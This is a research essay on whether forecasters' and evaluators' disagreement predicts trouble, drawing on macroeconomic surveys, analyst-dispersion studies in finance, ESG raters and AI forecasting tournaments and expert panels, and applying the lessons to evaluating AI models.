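People agree more after some of the worst economic shocks. *Agreed and Disagreed Uncertainty* (Gambetti, Korobilis and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes two kinds of episode in which uncertainty rises, meaning that forecast errors are likely to be larger. The uncertainty is *agreed* if disagreement is low at the time and *disagreed* if it is high.

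In their model, a shock hits the economy and each person receives a private signal about it, equal to the shock plus some personal noise. Disagreement is greatest when half the signals are positive and half negative. A revised version of the paper, Gambetti, Korobilis and colleagues (2026), works through three cases:

| Typical size of the shock | Typical size of the noise | People whose signal has the wrong sign | Disagreement (0 to 1) |
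|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 16% | 0.32 |
| 2 | 1 | 2% | 0.05 |
| 1 | 2 | 31% | 0.62 |

Uncertainty is higher in the second and third rows than in the first. In the second row, the shocks are larger and so harder to forecast, but disagreement almost vanishes because nearly everyone can see that something bad has happened. In the third row, the economy is no more volatile than in the first, but people have worse information about it, so disagreement nearly doubles.

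Gambetti and colleagues measured disagreement using a monthly survey of at least 500 American households. Their index is 1 minus the gap between the shares of optimists and pessimists. If 60% say that business conditions are better and 30% say worse, the index is 0.7. If 10% say better and 80% worse, it is 0.3. From 1978 to 2019 the index tended to fall when uncertainty rose, with a correlation of −0.63. Rises in agreed uncertainty preceded long declines in production, employment and consumption, while rises in disagreed uncertainty of similar size had no clear effect.

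For consumers, then, *low* disagreement at an uncertain time was the bad sign. This does not necessarily contradict the G7 findings, because the two studies measure different things. The household index records only the direction of change people expect. If everyone says "worse", it shows complete agreement, even if some people expect a mild slowdown and others a collapse. Professional forecasters give numbers, so the same situation would produce a wide spread. The 2023 version warns that its measure differs from disagreement among professional forecasters.

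The timing is less certain than the contrast, because consumers agree more once a recession is visible, so low disagreement may partly reflect a downturn that has already started. The 2026 version uses a natural experiment to try to separate cause from effect. On 16 March 2022, shortly after Russia's invasion of Ukraine had raised uncertainty, the Federal Reserve issued a policy statement. People surveyed after the statement disagreed less about inflation than those surveyed before it, and a standard rise in uncertainty reduced their spending plans by 6.6 percentage points more. That supports the theory, though the statement could have changed spending plans in other ways.

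Disagreement can also fall because everyone's information is out of date. *Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information* (2026) calls this the "stale-consensus effect". As their information ages, forecasters become less certain of the present, but their forecasts converge because they all move towards the same long-run average.

### Recent evidence

Most of these studies use data from before 2020, so they exclude the pandemic recession, a common shock that earlier disagreement about the economy could not have been expected to reveal.

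The spread behaved unusually again in 2025. Forecasts for the current year normally converge as the months pass, but BNP Paribas' *Charts of the Week* reported that 2025 departed from this pattern, based on forecasts from more than 130 institutions between October 2010 and August 2025. One year isn't enough to establish whether such a departure predicts anything.

*Do Vibes Predict Recessions?* (Petrosky-Nadeau, Sung and Wilson, 2026) compares "hard" data, such as output and interest rates, with "soft" data on beliefs and sentiment as predictors of recessions. The soft data include households' expectations and the tone of news reports, but not disagreement among professional forecasters. In forecasts using only what was available at each date from August 1999 to May 2026, soft data caught more downturns than hard data but also gave more false alarms. In 2022, for example, consumer sentiment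 fell to historic lows while output and employment held up. Soft data alone did about as well as hard data or better, especially up to six months ahead, and combining them often improved the forecasts. The combined model tended to keep a soft-data warning when hard data also pointed to weakness, and to give it less weight otherwise.

The other paper, *Reading the Room with AI* (2026), is about disagreement that members of the Federal Reserve's rate-setting committee do not declare. Adding this "hidden dissent" to the professional consensus improved forecasts of the range of possible growth over the next year by 11%, and forecasts of the centre of that range by 12.5%. It was also the only one of nine measures that predicted the error in the consensus forecast. The result was weaker for the lower part of the range, where recessions lie, so it supports the error claim better than the harm claim.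 It also suggests that official statements can leave out the most useful disagreement.

### How early the signal comes and how far to trust it

The studies suggest that the spread of professional growth forecasts is a coincident signal of recession that also gives some advance warning. It is well established that the spread widens during recessions in most G7 countries. The evidence that it widens beforehand comes mainly from two or three recessions in Bürgi and Sinclair's work and the modest year-ahead effect that Kakar found. Nobody has shown that it reliably leads recessions by a fixed number of months. The false-alarm rate is uncertain, but the spread's spikes in the 1980s and its widening in good times suggest that the rate is high.

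A coincident signal can still be useful if the event is officially recognized late. Petrosky-Nadeau and colleagues note that, since 1979, the NBER committee has taken about seven months on average to announce that a recession has started. A spread that widened in a recession's first month would therefore precede the announcement by about half a year. Analysts would also need the average forecast and the hard data, because the spread alone doesn't distinguish a coming recession from a boom.

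### What AI evaluation lacks

Economists reached even these cautious conclusions only because recessions recur. Researchers can treat the downturns of 1990 and 2001 as two cases of the same kind of event, and can add other countries when there are too few American cases. A model that breaks into a company's network and a chatbot that encourages self-harm are hard to count as the same kind of event, and the models change from one incident to the next.

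Economists also agree on what they are counting. Even so, Kakar found that some of the 26 quarters of falling output were outside official recessions, although those recessions covered about the same number of quarters. The problem is much worse for AI incidents, which have no shared definition and no committee to date them.

Forecasters in the economic surveys also answer the same questions every quarter, whether or not anything has happened, so researchers can see what level of disagreement is normal. Evaluators of AI models mostly publish around a release or after an incident. If nobody records their judgments in the quiet months, disagreement that grew before an incident will appear in the record only afterwards and will look like a lagging signal. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel does survey experts on a regular schedule, but its questions are mostly about AI in general.

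Panels that judge a single AI model are also very small. If answers follow a normal distribution, chance makes the standard deviation of three answers vary from panel to panel by about 46% of its true value, compared with about 13% for 30 answers. With three evaluators, an increase as large as the 44% seen in G7 recessions could easily occur by chance.

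## What disagreement among financial analysts shows about company trouble

Recessions are rare, but thousands of companies report profits every quarter, and brokerage analysts forecast those profits year-round. Each month, finance researchers can therefore compare companies that analysts disagree about with companies they agree about. Their question is also closer to the one about AI models, because they want to know which company will disappoint rather than when the whole economy will.

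### Shares that divide the analysts

In *Differences of Opinion and the Cross-Section of Stock Returns*, Diether, Malloy and Scherbina (2001) studied American shares from 1983 to 2000. They measured the dispersion of analysts' forecasts of a company's earnings per share for the current year as the standard deviation divided by the absolute value of the average forecast. A standard deviation of 10 cents gives a dispersion of 0.1 if the average forecast is $1, and 0.5 if it is 20 cents.

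Each month they sorted the shares into five equal groups by the previous month's dispersion, then recorded how each group performed over the next month. They left out shares priced below $5, which are hard to trade, and companies with only one analyst. The average monthly returns, in percent, were:

| Dispersion of forecasts | Smallest companies | Largest companies | All companies |
|---|---|---|---|
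| Lowest fifth | 1.52 | 1.48 | 1.48 |
| Second | 1.12 | 1.35 | 1.36 |
| Middle | 0.99 | 1.36 | 1.23 |
| Fourth | 0.76 | 1.33 | 1.12 |
| Highest fifth | 0.14 | 1.20 | 0.69 |

For all companies, the gap between the top and bottom rows is 0.79 percentage points a month, or 9.48 a year. The high-dispersion companies had more volatile earnings and share prices, but their shares returned less. This was a surprise, because investors normally expect a higher return for holding a riskier share.

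About 68% of the gap arose because the most disputed shares did worse than the middle group, and the rest because the least disputed shares did better. Wide disagreement was therefore a stronger signal than close agreement. The gap was much larger for small companies and was not statistically significant for the largest. It also weakened over time. It was significant for companies of every size from 1983 to 1991, but only for the smallest from 1992 to 2000.

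A rounding error could have substantially changed Diether and colleagues' result. The standard database adjusted old forecasts for later share splits, in which a company replaces each share with several cheaper ones, and then rounded them to the nearest cent. After a tenfold split, forecasts of 10 and 14 cents both became 1 cent, so the analysts seemed to have agreed. Companies usually split their shares after the price has risen a lot, so the adjusted data would have put many future successes in the low-dispersion group and made agreement look like a better sign than it was. Diether and colleagues avoided this by using the original forecasts. Anyone who reconstructs the spread of AI evaluators' judgments from summaries written after an incident could make a similar mistake.

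### Prices that follow the optimists

Diether and colleagues favour an explanation from the economist Edward Miller, who argued in 1977 that share prices reflect the views of optimists when pessimists can't easily bet against a company. Pessimists usually do this by *short selling*, which means borrowing a share, selling it and hoping to buy it back for less. Short selling costs money, and for some shares it is nearly impossible. Pessimists who can't do it stay out of the market.

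Suppose two shares are for sale and each of five investors will buy one if the price is no higher than what they think it is worth. If they value it at $8, $9, $10, $11 and $12, the price can rise to $11 and both shares will still sell. If they value it at $2, $6, $10, $14 and $18, the price can rise to $14. The average valuation is $10 in both cases. If that average is right, buyers who pay these prices eventually lose 9% in the first case and 29% in the second.

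In this example, the company does as well as the average investor expected, and its shares fall only because the people who bought them had expected more. A low return after wide disagreement is therefore evidence that the price was too high, not that the company got into trouble.

The returns in the table count against other economists' prediction that dispersion would make no difference. They had reasoned that a rational dealer would allow for the missing pessimists when setting the price. Several details also fit Miller's argument. Small companies' shares are usually the hardest to sell short, and short selling became cheaper during the 1990s, when the gap shrank. Among smaller companies, between 11% and 33% of the gap arose in the three days around earnings announcements, when optimists learn that they were wrong. Diether and colleagues also cite a study by Chen, Hong and Stein, who measured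 disagreement by how many mutual funds held a share. When fewer funds held it, suggesting that more investors had turned pessimistic and left, later returns were lower.

Among companies in the S&P 500 index, low-dispersion shares beat high-dispersion ones by 0.48 percentage points a month, although the evidence for this was statistically weak. This result doesn't fit well with Miller's argument, which implies little or no gap in the index because its companies are large and their shares are cheap to sell short.

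### A rival explanation based on debt

Johnson (2004), in *Forecast Dispersion and the Cross Section of Expected Returns*, showed that the same pattern could appear even if every investor were rational and short selling were free. Johnson treats dispersion as a sign of uncertainty about what a company's assets are worth, and the argument depends on the company having debt.

Suppose a company's assets are worth $100 and it owes lenders $60, so its shares are worth $40. A second company also owes $60, but its assets are equally likely to be worth $160 or $40. Its assets are still worth $100 on average, but its shares are worth either $100 or nothing, because the lenders bear any further loss. The shares are therefore worth $50 on average.

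If a strong economy raises the value of all assets by 10%, the first company's shares go from $40 to $50, a gain of 25%. The second company's assets are then worth either $176 or $44, so its shares are worth either $116 or nothing. Their average value is $58, a gain of 16%, so they are less sensitive to the economy. Investors demand extra return mainly for risks they can't avoid by holding many different shares, and the most important of these is the state of the economy. They will therefore accept a lower return on the second company's shares, even though they know less about the company. In Johnson's calculations, for a company with debt equal to 60% of its assets, moving from low to high uncertainty could cut the expected return by 2 to 8 percentage points a year.

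Without debt, both companies' shares would gain 10% and the uncertainty would make no difference. This gives a way to test the two explanations against each other. If Johnson is right, dispersion should matter more for companies with more debt and not at all for companies with none, whereas Miller's explanation implies that it should matter most where short selling is hardest.

Johnson tested the prediction about debt on monthly data from 1983 to 2001, and it mostly held. Higher dispersion was associated with lower returns mainly at companies with debt, while companies without debt had about the same expected return whether or not analysts agreed. The combined effect of debt and dispersion was significant in all but one of the main versions of the test. The theory assumes that dispersion tracks uncertainty. Johnson supports this with Zarnowitz and Lambros's finding that the two tended to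 rise together among economic forecasters, but advises caution in applying that finding to company analysts.

Later evidence on short selling favours Miller. In *Machine Forecast Disagreement*, Bali, Kelly and colleagues (2023) replaced human analysts with 100 simulated investors, each a machine-learning model that predicted share returns from a random half of 153 company characteristics, and measured how far the predictions differed. Among the third of shares most expensive to borrow, the most disputed returned 2.30 percentage points a month less than the least disputed, after an adjustment for common kinds of risk. Among the cheapest to borrow, the difference was 0.07 points. The gap was also more than twice as large on the day of an earnings announcement as on other days, which looks more like the correction of a mistake than a steady reward for risk.

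These results don't transfer directly to human analysts, because the machine measure had a correlation of only 0.23 with analysts' dispersion. Analysts' dispersion was also the weaker predictor. When Bali and colleagues gave large companies more weight, the gap in returns between the tenth of shares with the highest analyst dispersion and the tenth with the lowest was 0.42 percentage points a month, which was not statistically significant. Johnson acknowledges that the two explanations can both be true, but neither implies that a company analysts disagree about is more likely to suffer an accident, a fraud or a bankruptcy.

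### Pessimists who stop publishing

Analysts can distort the average forecast without anyone trading. Scherbina (2002), in *Why the Stock Market May Underweight Bad News*, argues that analysts with a low opinion of a company often stop covering it instead of publishing a low forecast. They do so because their employers may want the company's investment banking business, which pays far better than trading commissions, and because they depend on its managers for information. In 2001, according to press reports that Scherbina cites, the internet company AOL stopped returning calls from two analysts who had lowered their ratings of its shares.

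If the most pessimistic analysts say nothing, the published average is too high, and it is furthest off where opinions differ most. Diether and colleagues give the arithmetic. Suppose that analysts' true opinions follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and that anyone more than *k* standard deviations below the average keeps quiet. The published average is then too high by

σ × φ(*k*) / Φ(*k*),

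where φ is the height of the standard normal curve at *k* and Φ is the share of the curve below *k*. If *k* is 1, about 16% of analysts stay silent and the average is too high by 0.29σ. For a company whose analysts have a standard deviation of 10 cents, that is about 3 cents a share. For one with a standard deviation of 40 cents, it is nearly 12 cents. Silence also narrows the published spread to about four fifths of the true one, but the company that divides analysts more still shows the wider spread.

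The data are consistent with this. Analysts were too optimistic on average about every group of companies, and most optimistic about those with high dispersion. They also cut their forecasts for those companies the most as the year went on and the facts emerged. Scherbina also estimated, for each company, how strongly dispersion was associated with excessive optimism. Dispersion predicted price falls around earnings announcements only to the extent that it predicted this optimism. That result comes from an early draft whose margins of error still needed correcting. Some analysts may also start the year with deliberately high forecasts, which would produce some of the same patterns.

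*Suppressed Negative Information and Future Underperformance* (Scherbina, 2008) measures the proportion of analysts who stop updating their forecasts for a company. A high proportion predicted disappointing earnings and a fall in the share price when the company announced them. This is probably the most practical result in the finance literature for someone who monitors evaluators, because applying it requires only a list of who used to publish and who has stopped.

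### Disclosure and later profits

Profits measure how a company is doing more directly than share returns, which show whether investors were disappointed. *What Drives the Dispersion Anomaly?* (2017) tests whether dispersion in analysts' forecasts predicts profits, using data on 8,495 American companies from 1976 to 2014. When dispersion was one standard deviation higher, the next quarter's profit was lower by 0.66% of assets. The link remained after adjusting for the company's size, investment, past share returns and latest profit.

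The paper's explanation is that managers hide bad news. They see falling orders before outsiders do, and some of them publish vague figures in the hope that business will recover. Analysts then have little common information, rely more on their own sources and reach different conclusions. On this account, disagreement comes after the trouble starts but before the bad news is public, so it would be a lagging signal for managers and a leading signal for everyone else.

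Two findings support the explanation. The link between dispersion and low returns was strongest at companies whose accounts contained large unexplained adjustments, a common sign of poor disclosure, and it weakened steadily as disclosure improved. The link also stopped being statistically significant after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a 2002 American law that tightened company reporting and punished managers who manipulated it.

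The timing is weaker evidence than it seems, because Diether and colleagues found that the effect was already fading among all but the smallest companies in the 1990s, before the Act. Cheaper short selling and faster information may have continued to weaken it after 2002. The paper also argues that low profits fully explain the low returns, since dispersion no longer predicts returns once the analysis accounts for future profits. But if optimists had bid up a share and the company then earned less than they hoped, adjusting for those earnings would also remove most of Miller's effect.

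Another problem with treating this as proof that disagreement predicts trouble is that dispersion again means the standard deviation divided by the average forecast. A company that everyone expects to earn very little therefore scores high even if analysts hardly differ. The adjustments do not include the average forecast, so some of the link with low profits could mean only that analysts correctly expected low profits. Diether and colleagues checked this for share returns and found that the plain standard deviation still predicted low returns, while the average forecast did not. The same check on profits would be a much better test of whether disagreement predicts trouble.

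### Warning or symptom

Dispersion in analysts' forecasts is little use as a warning if it rises only once a company is visibly in trouble. Avramov, Chordia and colleagues (2009), in *Dispersion in analysts' earnings forecasts and credit rating*, found that the link between high dispersion and low returns came from a small number of companies with the worst credit ratings, and only while their credit was deteriorating. In those periods, their share prices fell sharply as dispersion rose.

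A follow-up paper, *Anomalies and Financial Distress* (Avramov, Chordia and colleagues, 2010), shows that few companies were responsible for the effect. It disappeared when the researchers left out companies rated BB+ or below, which rating agencies consider speculative. These companies made up less than a tenth of the market value of all rated companies. The effect also disappeared when the researchers left out the period from six months before each downgrade to six months after it. Shares in the worst-rated third of companies lost an average of 26% in the six months before a downgrade, 14% in the month itself and 17% in the six months after.

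An earlier version of the follow-up, *Asset-Pricing Anomalies and Financial Distress* (2009), reports that among the worst-rated companies, share returns turned negative about fifteen months before a downgrade, while dispersion increased around the time of the downgrade. Investors had already been selling for a long time, so dispersion looks like a coincident signal at best.

But the test that leaves out downgrades can't settle whether dispersion is a symptom or a good warning, because it would give the same result either way. Even if dispersion rose three months before every downgrade and at no other time, removing the six months before each downgrade would also remove the warning from the data. The order of events is better evidence, and it favours the view that dispersion is a symptom. The studies also cover only companies with a credit rating, which tend to be larger than the small companies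 where Diether and colleagues found the biggest gap.

Any warning that dispersion gives is short. When Diether and colleagues waited before acting on the forecasts, the gap in returns shrank, and after more than five months it was no longer significant. Other measures seem to give better warning. In *Analyst consensus revisions and credit rating actions*, Yao found that a credit downgrade was more likely after analysts had lowered their average forecast, while downgrades did little to predict later forecast revisions, so the average forecast moved before the ratings did. According to *Short Interest, Returns, and Unfavorable Fundamental Information* (2016), the number of shares sold short predicts bad news and disappointing earnings several months before the information becomes public. Short sellers lose money if they are wrong, so their bets show how strongly pessimists hold their views,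 which a spread of published opinions doesn't.

### Raters of corporate conduct

Several firms rate companies on environmental, social and governance (ESG) conduct, such as pollution, treatment of workers and honesty of management. These ratings resemble evaluations of AI models more than earnings forecasts do. Raters have no agreed standard of good conduct, depend heavily on what companies disclose, and hope to anticipate a scandal or an accident rather than a number in the accounts.

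Serafeim (2020), in work with Aaron Yoon, tested whether the ratings predict later ESG news. According to Mirova's *Stock Price Reactions to ESG News*, the data combined daily news about thousands of companies up to 2018 with ratings from three large providers. Companies with better average ratings went on to have better news, but the average rating predicted news less well for companies on which the raters disagreed widely.

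This supports the error claim but not the harm claim. Suppose three raters give one company 58, 60 and 62 out of 100 and another 20, 70 and 90. Both average 60, but that average is a better guide to the first company's future than to the second's. An official could not conclude from this finding that the second company is more dangerous.

When raters disagreed widely, the ratings from the rater with the best record of predicting news also predicted later share returns. That rater apparently knew something investors had not yet taken into account. When evaluators disagree, it may therefore be better to check which one has been right before than to average them all, if there are enough past cases to tell.

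Some disagreement among credit ratings comes from differences between individual analysts. In *Does rating analyst subjectivity affect corporate debt pricing?*, Fracassi, Petry and Tate (2016) compared the ratings that different agencies gave the same company at the same time. The identity of the analyst accounted for 30% of the variation. Companies with more pessimistic analysts also borrowed less and grew more slowly, so a harsh rating can cause some of the trouble it predicts. A harsh AI evaluation could instead prevent the harm it predicts, by leading a developer to delay a release or add safeguards.

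### What carries over to AI

Miller's argument can't apply directly to AI models, because evaluators' opinions don't set a price. A low return is a loss for people who paid too much for shares, and a company's returns don't reliably show whether its products injure anyone else. The closest parallel to the optimistic buyer is the most optimistic developer acting first, but that depends on who can release a model, not on a market. AI evaluation also has no equivalent of short selling. Someone who thinks a model is dangerous can't place a bet that pays off if it causes harm, so they leave no public record of how confident they are.

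The argument about silence is the most promising one to apply to AI because it doesn't depend on a market. Suppose five evaluators put one model's risk at 8, 9, 10, 11 and 12% and another's at 2, 6, 10, 14 and 18%. If the most worried evaluator of each model says nothing, the published averages are 9.5% and 8%. The second model, which has the wider published spread, then looks safer, even though the average of all five estimates is 10% for both. If worried evaluators tend to keep quiet, then among models with the same published average, those with a wider spread should be more dangerous, which is the harm claim.

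This is a conjecture, and it depends on when evaluators withhold their estimates. In Scherbina's account, analysts keep quiet when their forecasts are far below the rest. If AI evaluators instead keep quiet whenever their risk estimate exceeds a fixed level, such as 15%, their silence could remove most of the visible disagreement about the most dangerous models. A wide spread would then suggest that evaluators felt free to speak. Nobody has measured which pattern is more common.

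The argument about disclosure could also apply to AI. If a developer withholds bad test results, outside evaluators will have less shared information and may disagree more. An official who sees wide disagreement could therefore ask the developer for the missing records and check them for bad results.

The finance measure should not be copied for AI risk, because it divides the standard deviation of the estimates by their average, and a low average raises the result. In finance, this picks out companies that analysts expect to earn little, which is at least a bad sign. For AI risk, it would pick out the models that evaluators consider safest. If evaluators put one model's risk at 0.1, 0.1 and 1%, and another's at 10, 20 and 30%, the standard deviation is slightly larger than the average for the first model but only about 40% of the average for the second. The first would rank as far more disputed,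 although every evaluator thinks the second is at least ten times as dangerous.

Even in finance, disagreement among analysts is a weak signal of trouble at any single company. Diether and colleagues found that the spread of analysts' forecasts explained only 4.5% of the variation in their errors about quarterly earnings. An investor who holds shares in hundreds of companies can profit from an effect that small because the mistakes largely cancel out, but they don't cancel out for an official who has to decide about one AI model.

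## What forecasting tournaments and expert surveys show about AI

People who forecast AI usually wait years to learn whether they were right, while stock analysts find out within months. Some questions from a 2022 tournament now have known outcomes, though, and in 2026 AI reached a mathematical milestone that the typical expert had expected in the 2030s. Nearly all the forecasts that can be checked so far are about what AI can do rather than the harm it might cause.

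### The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes a tournament the institute ran from June to October 2022. The 169 participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics and other threats. They forecast the answers to 172 questions, and the institute rewarded both accuracy and persuasive argument. Participants first forecast alone, then worked in teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts, and then in mixed teams. Finally, they read another team's arguments and revised their forecasts again.

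In the institute's 2023 report on the tournament, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, about eight times the median superforecaster's 0.38%. The two groups disagreed more about AI than about any other threat, and months of argument hardly changed anyone's mind.

The participants had written down their reasons, read one another's and had money at stake, so private evidence probably doesn't explain much of the gap that remained. Lasting differences in outlook are a better explanation, and if they are the cause, the gap doesn't help predict *when* anything will go wrong.

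Nobody can score the extinction forecasts any time soon, so the institute hoped that accuracy on short-term questions would show which group deserved more trust on the long-term ones.

### What happened to the forecasts of AI progress

By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known outcomes, and four of those concerned AI's results in tests and competitions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to the actual outcomes. The last two columns, calculated from those figures, show the gap in percentage points and the experts' odds divided by the superforecasters' odds.

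| AI result | Superforecasters | Domain experts | Gap (points) | Ratio of odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% | 12.1 | 2.7 |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25.0% | 17.8 | 4.3 |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% | 23.4 | 3.1 |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 6.3 | 4.0 |
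| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% | 14.9 | |

The experts were closer on all four, but both groups gave probabilities that were far too low. A forecast of 50% every time would have been more accurate than either group's.

A single event with a 25% chance would prove little by happening, but four such results are harder to attribute to luck. If the outcomes had been independent, the chance of all four would have been 0.2% by the experts' figures and about 0.003% by the superforecasters'. They weren't independent, because the same advances in language models raised every score. At the other extreme, if all four depended on a single development, the chance of all four was that of the least likely one, which the experts put at 8.6% and the superforecasters at 2.3%. Even on that assumption, the superforecasters were badly wrong and the experts mildly so.

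AI experts expected faster progress than superforecasters did, and progress was fast, so the gap between the groups pointed in the right direction. Both groups' forecasts were still too low because they shared most of their assumptions. They made their forecasts before the release of ChatGPT, from the same record of past scores, and neither foresaw how quickly models would improve. The experts' odds for the Olympiad were four times the superforecasters', but would have had to be more than ten times higher still to reach even odds. The error the groups shared was larger than the gap between them, which is consistent with a common shock. Anyone who assumed in 2022 that the truth lay between the two groups' forecasts would have been wrong on every one of these questions.

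The Olympiad result was the biggest surprise of the four. An analyst ranking the questions by disagreement in 2022 would have put it last if they measured the gap in percentage points, but second if they measured it in odds.

Disagreement between experts and generalists does not by itself show that the experts are probably right. Experts forecast more technical progress than superforecasters on both AI and climate questions, but on climate this made them less accurate. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, while superforecasters expected $4.50, and it cost $7.50. They expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, while superforecasters expected 0.32 million, and the total was 0.01 million. The simplest reading is that specialists expect more of their own technology. That happened to be correct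 for AI, but nobody could have used the size of the gap between the two groups' forecasts to tell which technology would disappoint.

Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which chance could explain. Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple rules, one assuming no change and one extending the current trend. The rules did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen, or quantities that change slowly. The median of everyone's forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's. So disagreement wasn't a reason to abandon the median in general, even though the median was wrong on AI.

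The institute has not yet been able to determine whom to trust on extinction. It sorted participants into quarters by short-term accuracy and compared their views of the risks by 2100, but the correlations were all close to zero. One of the two estimates, 3% or 0.38%, may be better than the other, but accuracy on 38 short-term questions, most of them unrelated to AI, can't show which.

Other questions resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will by then affirm that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%, a similar pattern to the Olympiad question.

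### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

Unlike a single tournament, the institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel can in principle show how the spread changes over time, because the same people answer surveys every month for at least three years. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel of 339 experts at its launch, including widely cited computer scientists, economists, staff at AI companies and policy researchers. The institute pays participants partly according to their accuracy, and the median expert spent 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys.

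For most quantities, each expert gives a low, a middle and a high forecast, with a 25% chance that the outcome falls below the low figure and a 25% chance that it exceeds the high one. Murphy and colleagues fit a smooth curve to each person's three figures and combine all the curves. Across all questions of this kind, individual uncertainty accounted for 49% of the total variance and disagreement for 51%. The method is weakest for rare extreme outcomes, which matter most for danger, because nobody was asked about outcomes beyond the low and high figures and their probabilities come only from the fitted curves.

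The share varied by question. Disagreement made up 47% of the variance for driverless taxi trips in 2030, and 59% for the share of new drug sales that would come from drugs discovered with AI. The drug question also shows how a spread can seem to grow with the horizon:

| Year | Middle half of the combined forecasts | Width (points) | Top divided by bottom |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 1.1% to 6.8% | 5.7 | 6.2 |
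| 2030 | 2.4% to 15.7% | 13.3 | 6.5 |
| 2040 | 8.4% to 53.8% | 45.4 | 6.4 |

The range is eight times as wide for 2040 as for 2027 in percentage points, but it hardly changes in relative terms. It widens in percentage points because experts expect the share to rise. A warning rule based on percentage points would therefore go off for almost any quantity that people expect to grow.

### A Millennium Prize problem by 2040

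In the panel's second survey, which ran from 18 August to 15 September 2025, participants estimated the probability that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for each of these seven mathematical problems, only one of which had been solved by then. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025), the median expert gave a 10% chance by the end of 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040.

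This was one of the questions that divided experts most. For 2040, a quarter of them gave a probability of 81% or more and a quarter gave 30% or less. A tenth gave at least 95%, and another tenth gave at most 10%. Yet experts, superforecasters and the public gave broadly similar answers as groups. Comparing only the groups, as the headline results of the 2022 tournament did, would have suggested a consensus.

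The forecasters' written reasons show why they disagreed. Many of the confident ones cited a January 2025 statement by the head of Google DeepMind that the company and a team of mathematicians were within a year or a year and a half of solving one of the problems. The problem turned out to be Navier–Stokes, which concerns the equations for fluid flow. Skeptical forecasters mostly ignored the statement or dismissed it as corporate talk, and one cited the Clay Institute's president, who thought AI was very far from contributing anything serious. Others argued that such problems need deep new ideas, which AI trained on existing mathematics wouldn't have.

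Some of the spread came from how forecasters read the resolution terms. The question required credible reports from the Clay Institute that AI had found a solution, or that people had found one and testified to substantial help from AI. Help counts as substantial if most of a panel of five specialist mathematicians agree that the AI's part was original and important and that the solution probably couldn't have been produced without it. Doubtful forecasters were predicting when a prize would be awarded, which the question didn't require. They pointed out that at least two years must pass between the publication of a solution and the award, which made 2027 and even 2030 look almost impossible.

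The first solution came within a year. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reports that on 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced that a group of 10,000 AI agents had shown that the Navier–Stokes equations can break down. According to Scientific American, the proof solves the problem as the Clay Institute wrote it but depends on an element that is missing from the problem as many experts picture it, so some may call the result a loophole. In October OpenAI proved half of another problem, the mathematical existence of quantum Yang–Mills theory. The other half, the mass gap, was still open in late November, so that proof can't satisfy the terms alone.

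On 20 November, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that the proof is about 17 million lines of code and that two organisations working on computer-checked mathematics endorsed it the next day. Alpöge guided the search and credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument.

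That settles the forecast in substance, more than a year before the first deadline, but whether it does so formally depends on the Clay Institute's wording. The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026), published on 4 December, calls the Riemann hypothesis the "most classical and compelling" of the seven challenges. But AIAIAI.FYI's *Clay Institute says Anthropic's Riemann proof is historic* (2026) reports that the institute will withhold the prize until mathematicians understand the proof and broadly accept it, and that computer checking alone does not meet the prize rules. The forecast sets a lower standard, requiring only a credible report of a solution. For Riemann, the five mathematicians would also have to judge how much Claude contributed. That should be easier for Navier–Stokes, where AI agents did the work, though the argument about the loophole could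 complicate the judgment.

If the question resolves "yes", an expert who gave 81% for 2040 will have a squared error of 0.04, and one who gave 30% will have a squared error of 0.49. If the institute took until 2028 to say that anyone had found a solution, the 2027 version would resolve "no", and the most doubtful forecasters would score best even though the proofs existed in 2026.

This is the clearest case so far in which wide disagreement among AI experts came before a large surprise about AI. The confident quarter had also noticed something real, since DeepMind's statement was nearly right about the timing, although another company got there first. This case supports the error claim. But disagreement accounted for about half the variance on the panel's questions in general, so wide spreads are normal. A fair test would compare the number of surprises on disputed and undisputed questions.

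Something similar happened on a question where the groups agreed. In April 2026 the best AI models could complete software tasks that take a skilled person 1.5 hours, with 80% success. The panel forecast the figure for the end of the year, and the three groups' medians were within half an hour of one another: 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. On 8 May, with the survey still open, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Anthropic's Mythos model. More than four fifths of the increase that the median expert expected by December had happened in under three weeks.

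### How opinions moved before and after ChatGPT

Other surveys go back further but are harder to use. AI Impacts, a research group, has repeatedly surveyed people who publish at leading AI conferences. Murphy and colleagues point out that such surveys leave out other kinds of expert and don't pay respondents for accuracy. Still, one of the AI Impacts surveys took place before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 and another took place after it.

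*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024), based on responses from 2,778 researchers, reports how forecasts changed between two surveys. In the summer of 2022, the combined forecast gave a 50% chance that by 2060 machines would outperform people at every task without help. By late 2023, that date had moved to 2047. The date by which machines could fully automate every occupation moved from 2164 to 2116. These two events sound nearly the same, so the 69-year gap between them in the 2023 survey is a good reason not to rely heavily on any of the dates.

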